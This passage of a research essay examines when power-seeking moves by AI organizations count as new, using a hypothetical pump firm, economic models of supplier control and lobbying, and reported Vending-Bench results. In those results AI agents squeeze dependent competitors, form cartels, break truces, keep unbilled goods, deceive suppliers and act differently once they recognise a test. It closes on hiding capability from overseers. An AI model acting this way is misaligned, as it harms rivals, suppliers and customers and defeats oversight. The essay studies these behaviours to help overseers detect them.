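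AI organizations are easier to test because researchers can rerun them. In the news task, Shen and colleagues assigned the view counts themselves and gave misinformation more views on average. They could rerun the same organization with accurate articles getting more views instead. If it still put misinformation first, the original result was probably a coding accident. If it switched to accurate articles, the organization would be responding to views, even if no agent had intended to promote misinformation. The test would work only if the agents could see the new view counts, since an organization can't respond to a change that none of its members can detect.

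The assembly behind the pump firm's purchase of the foundry is new if the firm was unlikely to produce it before. It is the firm's own strategy only if the firm would have acted differently had the rival not depended on the foundry. An accidental purchase is still a power-seeking move and leaves the rival just as badly off. But the remedy differs, because changing who checks the contracts may prevent an accident, while a firm that responds to its rival's dependence may find another way to exploit it.

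An accidental benefit can also become a strategy. If the firm notices that its market share rose after the purchase and keeps the exclusive supply terms for that reason, it would pass the causal test from then on, because the terms now depend on their effect. It would still have failed the test on the day of the purchase.

### What a new move reveals about a hidden planner

An investigator may also want to know whether the organization has a hidden planner, an agent that foresaw the gain and steered the others towards it. Finding a new and effective move should make the investigator more suspicious, but how much more depends on how often organizations without a hidden planner make the same move.

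Under Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies the initial odds of a planner by how many times as likely the move is with a planner as without one. Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If the firm would buy the foundry in 50% of cases with a planner and 10% without, the purchase is five times as likely with a planner. The odds become 5 to 4, and the probability rises to 56%.

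Now suppose that ordinary purchasing, finance and contract routines would lead to the purchase in 40% of cases without a planner. The purchase is then only 1.25 times as likely with a planner as without one, and the probability that there is a planner rises from 20% to 24%. The purchase is equally useful to the firm in both examples, which differ only in how often it would happen without a planner.

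A surprising move isn't necessarily strong evidence of a planner. If the firm would make a certain move in 0.5% of cases with a planner and 0.4% without, the ratio is again 1.25, however surprising the move is. The prior probability of a planner also matters. If it is 2% instead of 20%, even a move that is five times likelier under a planner raises the probability only to about 9%.

The evidence from Hutchins and from Axelrod's simulation should make investigators less confident that a clever result needed a clever plan, but it doesn't show how likely the pump firm was to buy the foundry without one. To estimate that, they could rebuild the firm with fresh agents that know only their own roles, and count how often it still buys the foundry. Fresh copies of the same model might share a tendency to plan for power, so the investigators should repeat the test with other models. If the purchase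 remains common, the original purchase is weak evidence of a planner.

They could then look for evidence that is harder to explain without a planner. In the alloy route, the purchasing agent turned down a profitable offer for metal that the firm didn't need. Suppose that, even among firms that end up buying the foundry, such a refusal is four times as likely with a planner. If the purchase itself is five times as likely with a planner, the two together would raise the probability of a planner from 20% to 83%. A message in which an agent explained the refusal by citing the foundry's coming shortage would raise it much further.

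## Whether supplier acquisition stays new once it recurs

How suspicious an investigator should be of the foundry purchase depends partly on how often firms buy suppliers for ordinary reasons. Firms do this often, and economists can explain most cases without assuming the buyer wanted to hurt a rival.

Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) starts from the fact that using a market costs money, because a buyer has to find sellers, learn their prices and negotiate contracts. A firm makes something itself when that is cheaper than buying it, and it stops expanding when organizing one more activity inside the firm costs as much as leaving it to the market.

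Oliver Williamson, in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and later work, explained which purchases are likely to be costly. Suppose the foundry spends $400,000 on moulds that fit only the pump firm's casings. The pump firm can then demand a lower price, because the moulds are useless to anyone else. A foundry that expects this will refuse to make the moulds, or will insist on a long contract that can't anticipate every dispute. Most of the problem goes away if the pump firm owns the foundry. Ownership also protects the firm in a shortage, when an independent foundry might serve another customer first.

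### What a rival's supplies are worth

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more aggressive motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money at first and recovers it only if the competitor leaves. Making the competitor's inputs more expensive can bring a profit immediately, even if the competitor stays.

Suppose two pump makers each choose how many pumps to produce. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each pump costs either firm 20 to make. Once both have adjusted to each other, a firm with unit cost c₁ facing a rival with unit cost c₂ produces

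q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3

and its profit is the square of that number. With equal costs, each firm makes 26.7 pumps and earns 711. Now suppose one of them buys the foundry and stops serving the other, which has to use a worse source that raises its unit cost to 35. The foundry's owner now makes 31.7 pumps and earns 1,003, while the rival makes 16.7 and earns 278. The price of a pump rises from 46.7 to 51.7, so customers lose too.

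Whether the rival can prevent the purchase depends on what the owner would do with the foundry. If the rival had to use the worse source, it would lose 433 and the owner would gain 292, so the rival could pay the foundry more to stay independent than the owner would pay to buy it. But the owner could instead keep supplying the rival and charge 15 more per pump. This would cost the rival exactly as much as the worse source and bring the owner another 250, raising its gain to 542, which is more than the rival would lose. If there is no other source, the owner could also cut the rival off and have the market to itself.

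| What happens to the rival's casings | Owner earns | Rival earns | Owner's gain | Rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent foundry serves both firms | 711 | 711 | | |
| Rival uses a worse source at 15 more | 1,003 | 278 | 292 | 433 |
| Owner supplies the rival at 15 more | 1,253 | 278 | 542 | 433 |
| Rival gets no casings | 1,600 | 0 | 889 | 711 |

The foundry's owner gains more by charging the rival more, or cutting off its supply completely, than the rival loses. The rival therefore can't afford to keep the foundry independent, even if it foresees this.

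The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) used both kinds of control. In 1905 it bought a company that mined bauxite, the ore from which aluminium comes, and had the seller promise not to supply ore to anyone else for making aluminium. A court decree cancelled that promise in 1912. Alcoa later sold aluminium ingots to independent mills, which rolled them into sheet that competed with Alcoa's own. In 1945 a federal appeals court found that Alcoa had for some years charged so much for ingots, and so little for sheet, that the mills could not make a living profit. In 2026, this kind of move can therefore be new only to someone in particular.

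### The vending-machine games

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has seen several models try something similar. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending-machine business to test whether an agent could act coherently over a long period. The paper also presents it as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

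In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and good ones can go out of business. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

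Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which Andon Labs put an earlier version of that model in the arena with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the prompt, the agents were told to maximise their profits relative to their competitors' and that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. The Mythos version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment for which the supplier had not billed it. Neither of the other models did these things.

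Anthropic gave no run count or rate for either behaviour. It regretted being unable to let Andon Labs test the final model. Based on other internal tests, it expected that model to behave at least modestly better.

Opus 4.6 had already done part of this. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* recounts that the model noticed a competitor desperately needed stock and sold it KitKats at $1.75 each, a 75% markup. Opus 4.6 profited from a shortage, whereas the Mythos version used a competitor's dependence to control that competitor's prices.

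The next reports don't show a steady trend. In late May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.8 as better aligned than its predecessors. The model still joined price cartels, but Andon Labs could not find the deceptive and power-seeking behavior it had seen in earlier models.

The move reappeared 12 days later in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. In its reasoning, the model described a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs does not report how often such plans occurred.

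It does give figures for price-fixing. In five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, Fable 5 would lead by at least this much about 5% of the time.

Claude Opus 5 tried a milder version in July, in games with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised TechCrunch's coverage, Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail pricing. TechFeed does not report how many of these offers it made.

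TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which refers to six arena runs, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The agents could report problems to a simulated management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

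In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported six solo runs for each model and four arena games in which the three competed. None of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. All three models still deceived suppliers.

The misconduct overview in Andon Labs' post doesn't mention making a rival dependent on wholesale supplies. That is weak evidence that the move had disappeared, partly because there were only four games. A model that made the move in half of its games would have a 6% chance of not making it in any of four games, and one that made it in a fifth of its games would have a 41% chance.

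The other unusual behaviour from April did recur in models from other developers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### How closely the games resemble the foundry purchase

A single agent ran each vending business, so these results can't show whether several agents would arrive at the same move by combining their work. The agents in an arena game compete with each other, so they don't form an AI organization either.

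The arena prompt also rewarded harm to rivals. In the example of the two pump makers, a firm that cares only about its own profit would give up at most 292 to push its rival onto the worse source, while one that cares only about its lead would give up as much as 725, because it counts every loss to the rival as a gain. An agent that squeezes a competitor under the arena prompt might not do so if its only aim were to earn money.

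This matters less for the pump firm than it might seem, because its owners have also set a relative goal, a larger share of the market. Pushing the rival onto the worse source raises the firm's share from 50% to about 66%. The threat of shutdown is a bigger difference, since the pump firm's agents face no comparable threat.

The vending agents also became suppliers themselves instead of buying a supplier. The pump firm's rival has only one source of casings, so whoever owns the foundry controls the rival's production. A vending competitor can look for another wholesaler, and a threat to cut it off works only if the competitor has let its other sources lapse or can't replace them in time. Buying the foundry is therefore more powerful, but it needs far more capital than a vending agent has at the start. Both moves give a firm control over something its rival needs.

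Some models also knew, or suspected, that the business was a simulation. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often used this to justify misconduct, for example reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Fable 5 might have been more careful with real customers, but the games can't show that.

The winners also did not need such tactics. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won an arena round by offering lower prices, and that Petersson called its conduct "basically clean". Fable 5 finished behind both competitors in its arena games. Control over a rival's supplies can be valuable in theory, but an agent that seeks it may be making a commercial mistake if its time is better spent on something else.

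### Is the wholesale squeeze new?

Under the repertoire criterion, it is uncertain whether the move was new even in April. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 made it in the games Andon Labs ran, but without a run count, nobody outside the company can tell how strong that evidence is. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard averages five runs per model. If the April comparison also used five, a model that makes the move in a fifth of its runs would have had a 33% chance of not making it in any of them.

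The three models also competed in the same arena. Once the Mythos version was supplying a competitor, that competitor could not become a wholesaler itself. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect which of them became a wholesaler first. A fairer comparison would give each model several games against the same competitors, none of which would try to become wholesalers.

The move may not have been new for the Mythos version itself, since we can't tell from a single reported case whether it was a habit or a rare idea.

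The answer is clearer under the chain criterion, because wholesaling is profitable from the first sale. An agent buys in bulk, resells at a markup and gains a little more control with each order. The unrewarded stretch is therefore close to zero, as it is for the pump firm's route through the order book, so the move is not new by that measure. Yet Fable 5's reasoning shows that it foresaw the later gain in control as well as the immediate profit. When an agent's reasoning is available, an investigator can find foresight in it directly, even if every step would have been profitable without foresight.

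The move is not new by the domain criterion either. Wholesaling and retail pricing both belong to commerce, and the arena's rules already allowed the agents to trade. The foundry purchase also stays within commerce.

Blockworks mentions that some agents coordinated their purchases to get bulk discounts. Like the pump firm's joint purchasing scheme, this could leave one agent in charge of the others' supplies. That agent may or may not later use its position to squeeze the others, so an overseer can't judge the arrangement from the first order.

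The fourth view adds nothing here, because a move can't be new to a firm with one agent if it is familiar to that agent. It would matter in the pump firm, where the purchasing agent might sell spare casings to the rival for a small profit, the contracts agent might add a standard clause letting the firm stop deliveries, and the finance agent might then raise the price. Each agent would be doing something familiar, but the firm would gain the kind of hold over its rival that the Mythos version had over its competitor.

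### When novelty expires

Whether the wholesale squeeze counts as new depends on the reference class. An antitrust lawyer could rightly call it old, based on business history. An evaluator at Andon Labs could rightly have called it new in April, based on the three models in the arena. A developer deploying Opus 5 in August could rightly have called it familiar, based on the Claude models that had appeared by then.

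Later events can't make false the claim that only the Mythos version made the move among the models compared in April. But the claim that no other model has tried it stopped being true by June at the latest, when Andon Labs published Fable 5's plan. Patent law avoids this problem by judging an invention against what was known on a particular date, so later copies don't make the original less new. Reports on AI agents could do the same by naming the models they compared and the date of the comparison.

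An overseer deciding what to look for needs a claim of novelty that can go out of date. Once the April report was out, a developer could have written a check for any offer that makes supply to a competitor conditional on its retail prices. That check would probably have caught Opus 5's discounts, but it would have missed Fable 5's plan until the agent acted on it, and it would miss the foundry purchase entirely.

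A broader check could flag anything that gives the firm control over something a rival needs. It would catch the foundry purchase, but also many innocent ones. Whether a move counts as a recurrence thus depends on how broadly the overseer describes it. For example, in the reports from April to September, Andon Labs saw only one model threaten to cut off a dependent customer, but saw three seek some hold over a rival through wholesale supply.

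A move that lapses and returns, like some of Tilly's forms of protest, does not become new again. An overseer who dropped the check in May, after the encouraging results for Opus 4.8, would have been unprepared for Fable 5 in June. Familiarity doesn't reduce the harm, since a rival that loses 433 the first time will lose as much the tenth time.

Recurrence can also change how people should see the first case. If most capable models turned out to squeeze competitors when given the arena prompt, the April result would look less like an invention and more like the first observed case of a common response. The published results are too sparse to settle this, since they contain one threat, one plan and one set of conditional discounts, with no data on how often each occurs.

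### Inherited or rediscovered?

The three models may have learned the move from what others wrote or did, or each may have worked it out in the game. Every large language model has been trained on text about wholesalers who squeeze shops, so the idea was available to all three. A later model could also have been trained on accounts of the Mythos case.

A business tactic could also pass from one Claude model to the next without any human writing about it. Anthropic states that the training data for Mythos Preview included synthetic data generated by other models, and later Claude models could pick up the tactic if they also learn from such data. Similar training could have the same effect, because it might reward the same aggressive habits in successive models. Andon Labs favours this kind of explanation for misconduct in general, arguing that models tend towards bad behaviour if their training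 environment rewards it.

Documents about a benchmark can reach later models. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and had read the paper about it. The model recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and finished 12th with $9,628.

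A model's memory of that paper can't explain the wholesale squeeze, because Petersson published it in February 2025, more than a year before Anthropic reported the Mythos case. But later reports could reach a model in the same way. Anthropic limits what it publishes about its own test scenarios so that future models won't learn to recognise them.

The timing is some evidence that Fable 5 did not learn the move from the April report. Andon Labs published the plan only nine weeks later, which left little time for the report to enter the model's training. Fable 5 could also have learned the move from synthetic data or similar training, without the report.

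All three cases also involve Claude models, although GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played in the same arenas. If general knowledge of business history were enough to prompt the move, some of those models would probably have tried it too. Something that Claude models share, such as training data or methods, would explain this evidence better, though the move could easily fail to appear in a handful of games even if other models sometimes make it.

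The duplicate shipments look different. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all kept goods they had not paid for, and they could quite plausibly have discovered this move independently. Any agent that cares only about its bank balance has a reason to keep a free box of drinks, so it needs no precedent. The move is also simpler than building up a competitor's dependence, which takes several steps and some idea of how that dependence would be useful.

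A developer could separate the explanations by training two copies of a small model, one of them without any reports about Vending-Bench, and comparing how often each makes the move. If the rates were the same, the reports would not be the cause. The developer could also disguise the game, for example by replacing vending machines with ferries that need fuel. An agent that was recalling Vending-Bench should then make the move less often, while one that was reasoning about its competitors should make it about as often as before.

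Changing the payoffs would be another good test. If competitors could replace a supplier within a day, making them dependent on that supplier would be nearly worthless. An agent that reasons from its situation should stop trying, but one repeating a remembered tactic may continue.

The most demanding test would use a kind of dependence with no close precedent in business. For example, every vending machine might need a new access code each morning, which the agents could buy and sell. An agent that bought up the codes to control its competitors' prices could not have copied that move from a business history. It might still have generalised from other shortages, as human inventors do.

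Four or six games are too few for any of these comparisons. A researcher would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 20% in how often the agent makes the move. Andon Labs puts the cost of a solo year at $476 for Opus 5.5, so 78 year-long games would cost about $37,000 for that agent alone. Running the competitors would cost extra.

The answer would affect whether the squeeze counts as new in Boden's personal sense. It does if the agent works it out for itself, even if Alcoa did it first, but not if the agent copies it. The origin makes no difference on the probability reading of a repertoire.

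The move's origin matters more for prevention. If models inherit the move from particular documents or from other models' output, developers can try to remove that material from the training data. If agents can work it out from the situation, removing it won't be enough. For example, a purchasing agent that can see from the foundry's order book how much the rival depends on the foundry could think of buying it without having read about Alcoa.

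## Whether lobbying regulators is new when firms do it routinely

Owning the foundry raises the rival's costs only while the rival has no good alternative source of casings. A compulsory standard can also raise a rival's costs, and the firm doesn't have to buy anything, because the government enforces the standard.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can compel people in ways that no company can, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. He also explained why an industry might prefer rules to cash, using US oil import quotas as an example. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been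 just as attractive to the industry, except that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

Stigler's main example of a burden on rivals was the weight limit on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half the variation between states. The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it doesn't show who asked for the limits, and a state with good roads had reason to allow heavier trucks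 anyway.

Many people now call Stigler's idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his article. A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a narrower version of the idea, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can make people safer and still reduce competition, because large firms bear its costs more easily. Peltzman's examples are US testing requirements for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed.

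### When a costly standard pays

In the earlier example, the two pump makers each earn 711 when both have unit costs of 20. Suppose a leak-testing standard adds 4 to the firm's cost per pump and 12 to its rival's, because the rival has to redesign its casings. The firm's unit cost rises to 24 and the rival's to 32, so the firm makes (100 − 48 + 32) / 3 = 28 pumps and earns 784, which is 73 more than before, even though its own pumps now cost more to make.

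| Standard | Added cost, firm | Added cost, rival | Firm earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 711 | 711 |
| Equally costly for both | 4 | 4 | 642 | 642 |
| Harder for the rival | 4 | 12 | 784 | 400 |
| Rival exempt | 4 | 0 | 576 | 784 |

In this model, the firm gains whenever the standard adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. A fixed fee can also raise the firm's profit. If the rival already had unit costs of 35, it would earn 278 and the firm would earn 1,003. An annual certification fee of 300 would drive the rival out of business, and the firm would then earn a monopoly profit of 1,600, or 1,300 after the fee.

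If small pump makers win an exemption, the firm will lose 135 from the standard it asked for, as the last row of the table shows. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

### Routine for one firm and a first for another

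Companies can profit from lobbying, but most don't do it, at least not directly. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10% of them reported any lobbying in those nine years. But a company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next, and the figure was above 80% in every main sector.

These numbers imply that companies rarely started lobbying. If about 326 companies ever lobbied, at most about 40 a year can have started for the first time after 1998, which is little more than 1% of those that weren't lobbying.

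Part of the persistence could reflect size, since the companies that lobbied had about four times the sales of those that didn't. Kerr and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time. Having lobbied the year before still raised the chance of lobbying by 44 percentage points, and their other methods gave larger effects. The effect also remained after they accounted for year-to-year changes in each industry. So two pump makers facing the same regulator can have very different chances of lobbying, depending on whether they lobbied the year before.

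In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Earlier legislation had fixed the date, so lobbying in 2004 can't have caused the fall. Among 171 large companies that held many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6% to 12% in a year. Half of the companies that lobbied on it in 2004 had not done so in 2003, but all of them had already lobbied on something else. In the full sample, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied at all in the previous three years. Even companies that relied heavily on the visas generally did not lobby on the issue if they had no history of lobbying.

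Kerr and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting to lobby. A company has to find lobbyists, teach them its business and build relationships with officials. After that, it can easily switch issues, and 60% of the companies that lobbied two years in a row reported a different set of issues in the second year.

These figures miss some attempts to influence regulators. A small company may leave lobbying to a trade association, and the disclosure law does not count written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying. A pump maker that had submitted written comments to every consultation for a decade could therefore appear in them as never having lobbied.

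### What AI systems have done so far

Language models could do some of a lobbyist's work by early 2023. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had an OpenAI model judge whether bills in the US Congress were relevant to particular companies. When it judged a bill relevant, it drafted a letter asking the sponsor for changes. The model's judgments of relevance were better than answering "irrelevant" every time, but its predecessor's were not.

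More recently, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on rules proposed by 44 US agencies and matched them with the final rules. Agencies directly adopted the wording of 11% of the comments matched to provisions they had changed, and 26% of those matched to provisions that were new in the final rule. Shared wording doesn't prove that one comment caused the change, since several people may have suggested the same words, but it does suggest that a comment's wording can end up in the law.

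Spangher and colleagues also asked language models to comment on proposals from 558 rulemakings. The models reproduced the style of human comments much better than the substance, and only 18% to 30% of their claims matched one that a person had made. They were also less confrontational than people. GPT-5-mini recommended modifying the proposal in 86% of its claims and opposed it in 5%, compared with 44% and 30% for people. Most models agreed most often with comments from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may make more substantive comments.

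People have already used AI tools to influence a regulator's decision. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), a syndicated Los Angeles Times story, reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters. The agency usually received at most a handful of comments on an item. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the letters. California lawmakers later asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

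It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and the comments may not have decided the vote. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, and the consultant behind the campaign says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The consultant chose the goal and the method, so this isn't a case of AI agents deciding to lobby.

No published experiment appears to show an AI organization choosing to lobby without being told to. Most experiments couldn't show it, because the researchers fix the rules in advance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), for example, an AI purchasing agent chooses among five vendors under a rule that requires an environmental certificate. It can obey the rule or break it, but the test doesn't measure whether it would try to get the rule changed. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* notes that economic simulations often have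 only two agents and a fixed way for them to interact. None of the 12 tasks Shen and colleagues gave their organizations was about lobbying.

Two simulations do let the rules change. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as the legislature and revises the law after reviewing the agents' lawsuits. A company that exploits its workers can therefore bring about a new law by provoking complaints, but this is not lobbying. The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) share a common resource and vote on laws written as computer code, some of which can exile a member. This is not lobbying either, because the agents make the rules themselves rather than persuading someone else to change them.

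### A standard that nobody aimed at the rival

The pump firm could burden its rival through politics without any of its agents intending to. Suppose the regulator opens a consultation on leaking pumps and asks for cost estimates and suggested wording. The public affairs agent responds, as it does to every consultation about pumps. The finance agent supplies the testing cost of 4 per pump. The reporting agent drafts the standard by copying the test procedure from the firm's quality manual.

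That procedure requires a small opening in the casing, called a test port. All the firm's casings have one, but the rival's don't, so the rival would have to spend 12 per pump on a redesign. None of the three agents has this information. Everything they send is accurate, and the standard might well prevent leaks. If the regulator adopts it, the firm gains 73 and the rival loses 311.

*Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describes how economists moved from seeing lobbying as a trade of political support for favourable rules to seeing it as an exchange of information and resources. Policymakers often lack the time or expertise to work out what a rule would cost, so a regulator may welcome a firm's estimate. Here, the firm's influence comes partly from supplying the only estimate, which a busy official could easily take as the cost for the whole industry.

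Asking a colleague to check the draft may not help. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers in their software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. A reviewer in the pump firm could likewise confirm that the test detects leaks without asking who else can pass it.

The repertoire criterion classes this move as familiar. Each agent is doing something it does regularly, and GPT-5-mini's preference for modifying proposals suggests that a language model would readily offer new wording. In Simonton's terms, p is high and v is low, as with the agent that buys every supplier without knowing how that affects rivals. The answer changes if the developer describes the move as "proposing a test that the rival can't pass cheaply", because an agent would need information about the rival's casings to propose that knowingly.

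Under the chain criterion, the case looks newer than it is. The firm gains nothing until the regulator has adopted the standard and the rival's costs have risen, which could take years. The agents' three steps are therefore all unrewarded. But they cost almost nothing and each was part of an agent's job, so they are poor evidence of foresight. Setting up a lobbying operation would be better evidence, because someone had to expect the spending to bring a return. Among the companies that Kerr and colleagues saw start lobbying and then continue, the median spent about $74,000 in the first year, rising to about $200,000 a year.

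On the fourth view, the answer depends on how often the whole firm would produce this response. If each agent does its part nine times out of ten, the firm will produce it in 73% of consultations. The first occasion is then hardly new, since only a consultation was missing. But if the reporting agent usually starts from an international standard and copies the firm's manual only one time in twenty, the firm would produce the response in about 4% of consultations. The combination would then be new even though answering consultations was routine.

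A developer could test whether the firm was pursuing an advantage by rerunning the consultation with a rival whose casings have test ports but lack some other feature that the agents can see. The burden on the rival was a by-product unless the new draft requires that feature.

### Does a crossing count if it has an office and a budget?

The domain criterion is harder to apply. The firm used politics to change a market, but it did so through its public affairs agent, and the revised criterion doesn't count moves between domains that go through an existing channel.

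Someone who thinks the crossing should still count can argue that having an office for lobbying doesn't change what the firm gains from it. The firm is still using the state's power to compel, which it could never acquire by making better pumps, and the rival faces the same redesign whether the request came from a department or from an agent acting on its own. Exempting moves made through existing channels would also let firms easily make their political moves look familiar. A firm could create a public affairs agent with a vague brief in January and treat all its political activity from February onwards as routine. On this view, owners who want to know when their agents are gaining power outside the market should count every crossing.

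The opposing argument is that this confuses power with novelty. A request can be harmful without being new, and overseers can watch for harmful requests however common they are. Calling a crossing new is meant to identify something that people familiar with the firm would not have expected. Owners who pay for a lobbying office expect it to lobby, so an overseer would learn nothing if its ordinary work were labeled new.

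The lobbying data support the second argument. Companies rarely started lobbying, at a rate of little more than 1% a year, but those already lobbying changed issues frequently. An observer should therefore expect very different behaviour from a company with a lobbying office and budget than from one without them. But this settles only whether the move into lobbying is new. What an established office sends may still be unfamiliar, which is the main danger in the example of the vague brief.

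### New channels and new content

Judging the channel and the content separately is better. The test for a channel stays the same, and content is new if the firm was unlikely to send it, given its usual requests. A change of issue is not enough, because by that standard most companies that lobby would do something new every year.

Suppose the pump firm has often asked the regulator to make leak testing compulsory, but has never asked for its own laboratory to be the only approved tester. It has also never paid for a public safety campaign.

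| | Usual request | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Existing channel | Asks the regulator for compulsory leak testing | Asks the regulator to approve only the firm's laboratory |
| New channel | Funds a safety campaign for compulsory leak testing | Funds a safety campaign for approving only the firm's laboratory |

An overseer can find the campaign by checking budgets and permissions, without understanding pumps. To find the request about the laboratory, the overseer has to read what the public affairs agent sends. That request could matter much more, because rivals would have to submit their designs to the firm and wait for its approval before selling a pump. Yet the same agent can send it to the same official at no extra cost.

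The test-port standard also came through an existing channel, and its content is new only if the firm was unlikely to send it. An overseer could read the draft and find nothing wrong, because only someone who knows how the rival makes its casings would see the burden. The firm could publish the draft before submitting it, or the regulator could ask every manufacturer for its own cost estimate. Either step would give the rival a chance to object.

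The CiviClick campaign also used an existing channel, and opposing a rule because of its cost is ordinary. The campaign stood out because of the number of letters and the doubt about who had sent them. Someone reading a single letter would probably have noticed nothing, but the agency's staff could see that the total was far above normal. An overseer of AI agents would similarly need to track how many messages the agents send and in whose name.

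AI may also make new channels less unusual. Between 1998 and 2006, companies stayed out of lobbying partly because of the cost of learning the procedures and preparing the arguments, and a language model can do much of that work cheaply. It can't so easily replace years of trust between a lobbyist and an official. An AI organization might therefore start responding to consultations long before it could get a meeting with a minister, and the entry rate of about 1% is a poor guide to how often organizations will do so.

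## Whether hiding capability can be new in an AI organization

The pump firm's third move is to report less production capacity than it has and keep the difference in reserve. This is harder to see than lobbying, because a regulator can at least read what a lobbyist sends.

Managers have had a reason to hide what their plants can do for as long as planners have set targets. Planners judge what a plant can do next year by what it did this year, so good results bring harder targets. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls this the ratchet principle and describes it as an almost universal feature of economic planning. It leads to the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back output now so that their next target will be easier.

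### Why a plant holds back

Suppose a plant can make 120 units a year and its first target is 100. The manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target and pays a penalty of 1 for each unit below it. Each unit above 100 takes effort that the manager counts as a loss of 0.5. In the second year, the target is whatever the plant produced in the first.

| Output in year 1, then year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
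|---|---|---|---|
| 120, then 120 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| 100, then 120 | 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 10 |
| 120, then 100 | 20 − 10 = 10 | −20 | −10 |

By holding back, the manager loses 10 in the first year and gains 20 in the second. Producing 120 straight away would be better only for a manager who values next year's income at less than half of this year's.

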